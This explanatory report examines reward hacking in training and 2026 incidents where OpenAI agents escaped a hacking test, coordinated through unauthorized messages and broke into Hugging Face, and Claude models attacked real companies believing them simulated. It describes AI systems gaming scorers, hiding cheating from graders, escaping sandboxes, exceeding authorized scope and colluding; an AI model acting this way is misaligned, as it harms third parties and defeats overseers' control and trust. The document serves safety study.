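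The group comparison can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose a check catches one crossing in a group where the other 15 attempts failed. The crossing gets a weight of −3.9 whether the check scores it −1 or −5, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. In groups like this one, training weakens the habit only if checks catch crossings more often than crossings succeed unnoticed. The size of the penalty matters more when other attempts in the group have passed honestly.

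Withholding the point from an attempt that goes out of scope is not enough either, because all 16 attempts then score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Penalties have a further drawback, since a model can avoid them by staying in scope or by becoming harder to catch.

### Impossible tasks and honest stopping

Crossing the boundary must also score higher on average than honest work. If honest work succeeds half the time, crossing must average more than half a point. On an impossible task, honest work scores zero, so any positive average is enough.

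Developers don't usually set such tasks on purpose. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report on the break-in that unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it difficult to ensure that every problem in a large training run can be solved as intended. In May 2026, one training task required an agent without internet access to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The agent worked on the problem for a long time, then tried and failed to get online by attacking one of the few services it could reach.

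The right response to such a task is to stop and say that it can't be done. But in the group of 16, an attempt that stopped and explained why would have scored 0 and got a weight of −0.26, the same as one that submitted nonsense, so training would have made the AI slightly less likely to stop and explain.

Developers could give partial credit for stopping, but a program can't easily tell when the credit is deserved. It can run an answer to confirm that it works, but many failed attempts don't prove that no answer exists. If stopping always earned 30% of full credit, a model with a 20% chance of solving a hard problem would score better by giving up. It would then abandon the problems its developers most wanted help with. Rewarding stopping only on tasks that no model has solved has a similar flaw, because a better model might solve some of them.

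Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this difficulty by making tasks they knew were impossible. They took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version they altered the expected answer in one test, and in another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the written instructions if the tests conflicted with them, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, so a model could pass only by cheating.

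GPT-5 cheated on 76% of realistic multi-file tasks with an altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On shorter tasks with an altered answer, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests despite the instructions, while others wrote programs that recognized the tests and gave special answers.

Small changes to the set-up greatly changed how often the models cheated. On short tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. Under the strictest instructions, o3, an older OpenAI model, still cheated 33% of the time. The loosest instructions asked for a program that passed all the tests, so some of the cheating under them may have been a reasonable reading of an unclear request.

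In the standard set-up for the longer tasks, a model that failed the tests received feedback and had to continue for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. At least for the two OpenAI models, much of the cheating came from having no acceptable way to stop.

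Developers could use planted tasks like these in training and reward a model for flagging them. They would have to make the planted tasks hard to tell from real ones, or the model might learn to stop only on the planted ones. ImpossibleBench tested finished models from 2025, so it doesn't show which part of their training taught them to cheat.

### What OpenAI found in its own training runs

OpenAI's report provides more direct evidence about training. After the break-in, the company reviewed the written reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of earlier attempts and found that cheating had risen over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In the vast majority of cases, the model had found the answer on a public website or in a project's version history.

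The models also increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings outside the bounds of the task, especially when a tool or internet access they expected was missing or broken. One agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's "updated" time show a particular date. The site's interface had no setting for this, so the agent explored the system, gained full control of it and changed the time. Another agent had to recreate a hidden software library by testing how it responded to different inputs, but found a way to access the library directly and copied it.

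Both attempts earned a reward, so training reinforced the agents' behavior. Each check covered only the result. The post had the right time and the copied library matched the original, as they would have if the agents had stayed within bounds.

OpenAI's evidence that probing rose during training comes from part of one training run. The company didn't report a comparison run without broken tasks, so it's unclear how much of the rise those tasks caused. The models were also becoming more capable, so they may have probed more partly because they had become better at it. Still, the rise fits the arithmetic of the 16 attempts, and OpenAI is known to have rewarded probing in some cases.

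Some of the models tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders by erasing or altering their outputs and records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw to alter records of the models' actions changed the logs its graders and monitors used. It also found little sign that the models were trying to deceive human reviewers. The models openly described their plans to hide the cheating in their written reasoning, which made the plans easy to find. A model that did the same without writing it down would have been harder to catch.

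OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, but in rare cases agents working on separate tasks also found their own ways to exchange messages. During the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this behavior came from training with the official tool, where cooperating helped agents earn reward.

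### From cheating on tasks to pleasing the grader

A model might learn a separate trick for each broken task, or it might learn the more general strategy of working out what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its output. A model that has learned the general strategy could use it in situations its developers never trained it on.

A model that follows the grader is hard to distinguish by its behavior from one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy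 learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should be more willing than the second to sacrifice honesty to finish the task.

The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

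The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected would earn a reward. This is partly good news for developers, because a grader that actually rewarded honesty would produce honest behavior. But that behavior might not last if the model expected no grading, or expected the grader to reward something else.

Højmark and colleagues also tested programming choices where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader across 14 programming tests, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The results changed little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. In a separate experiment, they measured how far beliefs about the grader shifted the behavior of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The average shift was 33 percentage points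 for the ordinary model and 86 for a version trained to reward hack.

These results cover programming tasks, and the researchers tested o3 in a form that OpenAI does not release. The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too light to produce reward-seeking, or the effect may depend on features of OpenAI's training tasks that outsiders can't see.

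There is some theoretical reason to expect more reward-seeking as training grows. Working out what the grader rewards helps with nearly every task, while a trick that exploits one broken task helps only with that task. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied, even if it is very rare at the start. If this is right, adding variety, a standard remedy for narrow bad habits, could encourage a broader one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments.

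Learning to cheat may also lead to other kinds of misbehavior. Højmark and colleagues cite a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models trained on overt reward hacking also misbehaved in situations unlike those in their training. One explanation is that such a model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the job properly. Developers can partly prevent this spread by telling the model during training that the trick is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to go against what people want. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar spread in open models, including a small Olmo model, though only some of the misbehavior appeared.

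### Whether persistence can come with limits

An AI that gives up easily is of little use on hard problems. Claude Mythos Preview found its attack on the AES cipher only after a researcher told it to continue. OpenAI calls persistence crucial for complex tasks and points out that developers often want a model to find shortcuts. If training penalized every unexpected method, the model would lose some of the ingenuity that makes it useful.

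In principle, training can teach an AI both to persist and to respect limits. If a check reliably scores boundary-crossing attempts below honest failures, the same training algorithm makes crossing less likely. In *ImpossibleBench*, the newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so greater skill did not always bring more cheating. But GPT-5 had the highest honest performance of all the models tested and still cheated often. The problem has also persisted in newer models. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in 2026, had the highest cheating rate that the independent evaluator METR had recorded for any public model in one standard set-up.

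Rewarding good behavior directly can improve a model's behavior more broadly, at least for some models. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction improved models' behavior on several other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller open model, training it for 100 rounds with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per round. The model showed the same broad improvement and also became harder to talk into playing a harmful character. Their results on other models were much weaker. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

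Such lessons may not survive later training on tasks alone. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyzes a theoretical model in which an agent first learns from people how to balance its task against good conduct, then trains in an environment that rewards only finishing the task. Each round of this second stage pushes the agent back toward the task, and the number of rounds needed to undo the lesson is proportional to how thoroughly the agent first learned it. This implies that developers need to reward good conduct throughout training, not only at the start or the end.

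OpenAI says it will use reward models, which are AI models that score behavior, to discourage unsafe conduct throughout reinforcement learning for its most capable models. It also plans to set thresholds for intervening in a training run when misbehavior appears.

How well this works depends on what the reward models can detect. A rule such as "connect only to these three servers" is easy to check, so a model can learn it the same way it learns to program. Deciding whether a system's owner would have minded takes open-ended judgment, and a reward model that gets this wrong will sometimes reinforce the wrong behavior. A model could also learn to score well without respecting the limits the reward model is meant to enforce. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards will score well, so training will have nothing to penalize. Training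 can probably make a persistent AI respect limits that someone has spelled out and can check, but the evidence is much thinner for limits the AI has to work out for itself.

### Persistence on a task and a goal of the AI's own

A model that won't give up on its task may steal passwords, hide what it has done and look for help from other agents. A scheming model, meaning one that covertly and consistently pursues its own goal against the people in charge, might do the same things. But a scheming model would keep the passwords after the task is over, when a merely persistent one has no further use for them.

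Training on checkable results encourages persistence more directly. Each attempt gets its own score, so a model usually gains nothing by preparing for anything after that attempt. The concealment OpenAI found fits this pattern, because the models were trying to get credit for their current task.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly distinguishes reward-seeking AIs from schemers. A reward-seeking AI cares only about the reward for its current actions, so copies working on different tasks generally have no common goal to conspire toward. Many such AIs would also be satisfied with little. Redwood Research thinks they are more likely than schemers and easier to defend against, but it still expects an enormous risk that humans would lose control of them if they became vastly more capable than we are.

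Developers could test for the difference by cancelling a task partway through or giving the agent the answer. An agent that was only persisting should then have no further use for any access it had gained. If it kept expanding that access, persistence would no longer explain its behavior. The o3 experiment can't settle the question, because a model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

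The model GLM-5.3 has shown early signs of reasoning beyond its current task. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, observed that it occasionally considered, without being prompted, how its actions might affect its later training. For example, it sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. In the cases they describe, the model appeared to believe it was protecting the goals its developers wanted. A model with different goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and pursue those goals afterwards.

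## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test of hacking skill. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public, to search its servers for something that would help them pass. The agents were skilled enough to find unknown flaws in a real company's defenses, but they used that skill for a trivial purpose.

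Each task in the ExploitGym test gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that its attack worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed only the intended flaw and warned agents that any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done.

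About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

### From the test to Hugging Face's servers

The agents escaped their closed test environment, exchanged messages without permission, and tried to mislead the program they expected to score them.

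| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet and start exchanging messages. |
| 9 July | They work out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. |
| 10 July | They gain access to accounts at Hugging Face. |
| 11 July | They run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents join the attack. |
| 12 July | They reach administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems. Many agents then stop running, for unknown reasons. |
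| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI, and a security alert there leads to an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

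According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read some private data and gained access to other services, including the company's internal messaging. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The company still had to rebuild servers, replace passwords and keys, and bring in outside investigators.

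Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts. Its staff then asked commercial AI models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They used an openly available model on their own computers instead. In the espionage campaign of 2025, Claude had made the opposite mistake and taken attackers for security testers.

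OpenAI took a week longer to find out. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen logins and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier run of ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but the leaders in charge of the response did not realize how significant the agents' communication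 was.

### The tasks that nobody had solved

Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Yet 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Counting each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. If the same share holds for the tasks, about 270 to 360 can't be solved as intended, which is more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models have passed some of those tasks in other ways. OpenAI's scorer would not have caught that, because it didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag.

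The agent that started the main exchange of messages spent hours on its task before concluding that the intended flaw couldn't lead to the flag. It then asked other agents for ideas, though it could have stopped and reported the problem.

About 1,200 agents took part in the unsanctioned cooperation, which is at most 6% of the total if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. But of 533 agents that were already in contact with the others, more than 90% joined the attack, although some may have done so only briefly.

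Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. OpenAI observed that agents often turned to less acceptable methods as they kept working. But agents that run longer also have more time to come across the group. If each agent had a 1% chance of finding it in any given hour, about 10% would find it within 10 hours and 63% within 100, even if their judgment stayed the same. The rise in participation therefore doesn't by itself show that longer reasoning makes judgment worse.

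### A prize worth nothing

OpenAI gave the agents the overall aim of solving the task, but they chose many smaller aims along the way. Within hours of making contact, they could produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read ExploitGym's paper and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. So they began a large effort to find out how the scorer worked and how to get around it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

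Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 mentioned getting access or tools that the group could share, and 44 were exploring in case they found something useful. The investigators didn't have time to check the sorting in detail, but it fits the agents' own words. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent as observing that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

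The agents were wrong about the scorer. The published version of the test makes the second check, but OpenAI's version did not, so any agent with the correct flag could have passed by submitting it. Their belief was a reasonable inference from the paper, and it was hard to test because submitting an answer ended an agent's run. Their larger mistake was doing so much because of that belief. OpenAI concluded that they had done it all "for no improvement on evaluation score."

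Even if the belief had been right, the agents would have gained only a pass on a test whose sole purpose was to inform OpenAI, and a pass gained by cheating would have misled the company about what its models could do. To get it, the agents put an outside company's systems and private data at risk. They also set back OpenAI, which paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

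### Agents that knew they were out of scope

The agents understood that the attack was unauthorized. One reasoned that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was not part of the task, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the test, though they examined only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

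Better information about scope would therefore have changed little. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, models mistook real companies for part of a test. OpenAI's agents acted more like the officers who made NotPetya, if those officers were indifferent to bystanders. Most of the agents could recognize a boundary but did not respect it. This may be partly because OpenAI's training had rewarded some earlier attempts that crossed such boundaries.

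Many of the agents also kept working for days after they had the flag. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered reporting what was going on, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no way to reach anyone but didn't look for one. An easy way to report a broken task might have stopped some of the agents early, since GPT-5 cheated far less in *ImpossibleBench* when it could end a run by reporting the task to a person.

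A few agents declined to take part in some or all of the attack. One recognized another agent's work as malicious and stayed away from it. OpenAI quotes a second agent, which called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to join. A third kept using stolen access but refused to restart or delete any of Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk.

Some of the boundaries that agents did respect were odd. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents for their consent. Another vetoed the email because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed it was apparently the same one that had found the way into Hugging Face's accounts, so it had stopped a possible wrong to one researcher while helping with a much larger wrong to a company.

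### Poor judgment did not prevent coordination

Despite their poor judgment, the agents were good enough at working together to organize hundreds of others, which increased the damage they could do. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, most of them to share methods, ask questions and divide up work.

One agent acted as a manager. It had the same impossible task as the agent that had started the exchange, but a much larger budget. The first agent was running out of budget, so it wrote up its findings and handed over its projects. While the new manager was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. During the attack itself, other agents took over as leaders and assigned each group its own part of Hugging Face's systems.

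The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. When the agent responsible for one shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and waited for objections. None came, so it replaced the missing file. The first agent later returned and thanked it. After one agent accidentally posed as another, some agents adopted a way to prove who had written a message.

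Some agents gave up their chance of passing to help the group learn about the scorer. The group needed volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and sometimes pressured them. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were already close to zero. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

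The agents shared discoveries freely, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any of them tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. This doesn't fit well with Redwood Research's view that reward-seeking AIs on different tasks generally have no common goal. Self-interest partly explains this cooperation, since a general method of fooling the scorer would have helped all the agents, and some volunteers thought they had nothing to lose. The models' habit of cooperating, learned in training, may also have contributed.

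The agents' coordination also failed often. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Others ignored requests to pause or overwrote each other's work. After a few unexplained restarts of their systems, one agent announced that it had found a pattern and told a team to prepare for the next wave, which did not come when predicted. By 13 July the group still had no general way to get past the scorer it imagined. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the cooperation helped the agents and how much only distracted them.

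The agents didn't need good judgment to cooperate on the attack. Most were copies of one model, with similar tasks and the same mistaken belief about the scorer, so they seldom had to persuade each other that the project was worthwhile. Perhaps for the same reason, they often understood very terse messages at once. Many of the smaller jobs were also checkable, because an agent could see immediately whether a way into a server worked, and others could try it too. The group tested and spread technical discoveries quickly, but it was much worse at asking whether it should be attacking Hugging Face at all.

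Working together may even have weakened individual agents' judgment. One agent stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, which the first took as authorization to continue. Agents raised their doubts with the group instead of with a person, and the group usually wanted to carry on.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": the test contained impossible tasks, the models were very persistent, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. The company also blames missing safeguards. It later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut its rate of attacks on systems outside its ExploitGym task more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had also not used its AI monitors, which read models' written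 reasoning, on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI made these measurements itself, after the event, when it knew what to look for. They suggest that much of the behavior depended on the setting. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent found the way in that hundreds of others then used. Seven agents might never have formed a group, or they might just have needed more time.

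The claim that the circumstances were rare is harder to defend. OpenAI found that agents had been leaving each other messages during training since 12 May. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that, a day before its announcement, the company had described a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. In October, Willison (2026) quoted a statement from Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, confirming that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis and tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts. Those edits also appear to have begun on 12 May.

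On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. The combination of events may have been unusual, and OpenAI has reported nothing else as severe. But impossible tasks, persistent models and unauthorized messages had each appeared before, and a company that runs tests on this scale should expect them to coincide again.

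OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". It has since required monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing that involves tool use. It is also rewarding models for recognizing broken tasks and stopping safely, and training them to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents.

### The investigators' reading and its critics

When OpenAI (2026) first announced its role, it described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and said they had broken in to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues revised that account. In their reading, most of the agents already had a way to produce the answers and wanted to learn about the scorer, and many also wanted to help the group or make it generally more capable. Those motives are more worrying than an obsession with one answer, because an agent that values access for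 its own sake, or for its peers, has no natural stopping point.

The investigators found much less evidence of scheming. The agents did try to evade automatic security checks, but they rarely showed interest in deceiving people. The clearest exceptions were the misleading descriptions they attached to malicious changes at Hugging Face. They also discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, where agents covertly working against OpenAI would have had good reason to be more careful.

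Cotra drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, quoted in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026). She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover," in which agents would first take over the AI company. Her comparison was with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test to make its program pass. The estimate is her opinion about a trend, not a finding of the investigation. It depends heavily on whether future agents will try to hide from people, which these agents seldom did. But they did gain administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the company didn't notice until that day.

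Critics objected that the investigation was too narrow to settle such questions, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge most of its limits. OpenAI set the period to examine, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 to 13 July, which left out most of the earlier activity in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The agreed questions also did not cover whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it arose, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was lost, except where they noted it.

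The history of the investigation supports the critics. On the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with up to about 285 transcripts, which covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. On the third, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set, and they substantially revised the report again. When they picked 100 messages at random, they could link 99 to agents in their data. Their account of that one week is therefore fairly complete, but the revisions suggest that a wider investigation could have changed the findings again.

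There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they warn that its summaries may have made the agents look more honest than they were and exaggerated how impressive and well organized they were. That exaggeration would weaken the evidence that the agents coordinated well, but it could not account for the break-in itself, which Hugging Face recorded independently.

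Platformer points out that the law didn't require OpenAI to publish this much detail. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice when their data proved incomplete. But this access was voluntary, and a company could refuse it after the next incident.

Nobody has yet repeated the test with one thing changed at a time, which would be the best way to tell the explanations apart. Removing the impossible tasks, blocking the messages or giving agents a way to report a problem would each show how much that factor mattered. The investigators had no access to the main research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had locked it away after the attack.

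## Anthropic's three incidents, in which models took real companies for part of a test

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests of hacking skill for similar break-ins. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had got into real systems, at three organizations. OpenAI's agents generally knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but Anthropic's models mostly treated the companies they attacked as part of the test. Anthropic had wrongly told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

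Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the model received a fictional scenario and had to break into another machine on the network to find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environments, which were left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts put no limits on where the model could search. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. The earliest of these runs took place in April, but neither company noticed the open connection until July. The first two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

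In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a seventh run, from January, and revised much of the first account. By then the company had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### How the three models responded

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, whose fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success, then found the real company's website. It recognized that the site and its users were real but still downloaded user records and deleted an account. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the site had the right name and was reachable from the test network.

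Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious program on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026. A model's training data ends some time before people use the model, so the correct date can look wrong to it. Mythos 5 took more than a thousand further actions to get the program published, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number.

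The program was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that check new software for malicious code. One system leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's live database. The model mistook the automatic checks for scripted actors in the exercise.

An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's systems. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

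These attacks needed only basic techniques because the models did not have to defeat any particular defense. OpenAI's agents had to find an unknown flaw to escape their test environment, but these models already had a way out. A model that accepts almost any system as part of its test can also pick the weakest one it finds. If one system in 3,000 is badly protected, a model that scans 9,000 will find three on average and has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Most of the damage therefore came from persistence and a mistake about scope, and a much less skilled AI could have caused it.

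### False beliefs and bad goals

Like NotPetya's makers, Anthropic's models may have misjudged the situation or been indifferent to the harm. A third possibility is a bad goal, such as keeping the company's data, which would give an AI a reason to continue even after learning that the company was real.

To investigate, Anthropic replayed the runs many times from chosen points, altering the evidence in some replays. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding a record that showed the business was several years old made almost no difference, because the model already believed the company was real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and a message from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero.

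Opus 4.7's error was thus mainly about what it had permission to do, and information could correct it. The model questioned its permission on its own in only 1.5% of replays. But when researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that it did not.

The research model stopped partly by luck. When researchers replayed the incident from the moment the model recognized the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. The model's belief about whether the situation was real clearly affected whether it stopped, but it seldom reached the right belief without help.

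Mythos 5 is the hardest of the three to excuse. When it was given extra evidence that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the extra evidence. It gave up its original route only when told plainly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the program in 22% of replays.

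Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model had said this about only 1% during the incident. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the copies had not read the earlier material, including the false statement that there was no internet access. A sensible reader would have given that statement some weight.

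But the statement can't justify ignoring so much evidence. Suppose it made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each later observation was twice as likely on the real internet. After n independent observations, the odds that the internet was real would be

2ⁿ / 99

Seven observations would make the real internet slightly more likely than a simulation, and ten would make it about ten times as likely. In practice the observations are not independent, because a careful simulation would fake many of them together. Still, Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation.

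The model also became less likely to acknowledge possible real-world effects as it put more work into the plan. Shortly after choosing the plan, it acknowledged them in up to 88% of its answers to researchers' questions, but by the time it published the program, it did so in almost none. A reminder to stay within scope stopped it 90% of the time if that was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time if three of its own steps followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started.

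### Whether this was an operational failure

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test software and its setup were more to blame than the models' conduct. There is a good case for this view. The break-ins would not have happened without the faulty connection, and the prompts contained instructions to attack something and false information about where the models were. None of the models pursued a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to hide what it had done.

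Two of the models might also have stopped if the software had allowed it. In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outsider's system. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to end the task without penalty, the model used it every time, within four steps of discovering that its target was gone.

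Yet even in July, Anthropic conceded that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went "fall short of ideal behavior", whatever the model believed. That is hard to reconcile with a mainly operational explanation. The model had recognized that the act would be wrong on the real internet, so it had good reason to make sure it was in a test before going on. In September, Anthropic abandoned its earlier view, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty set-up.

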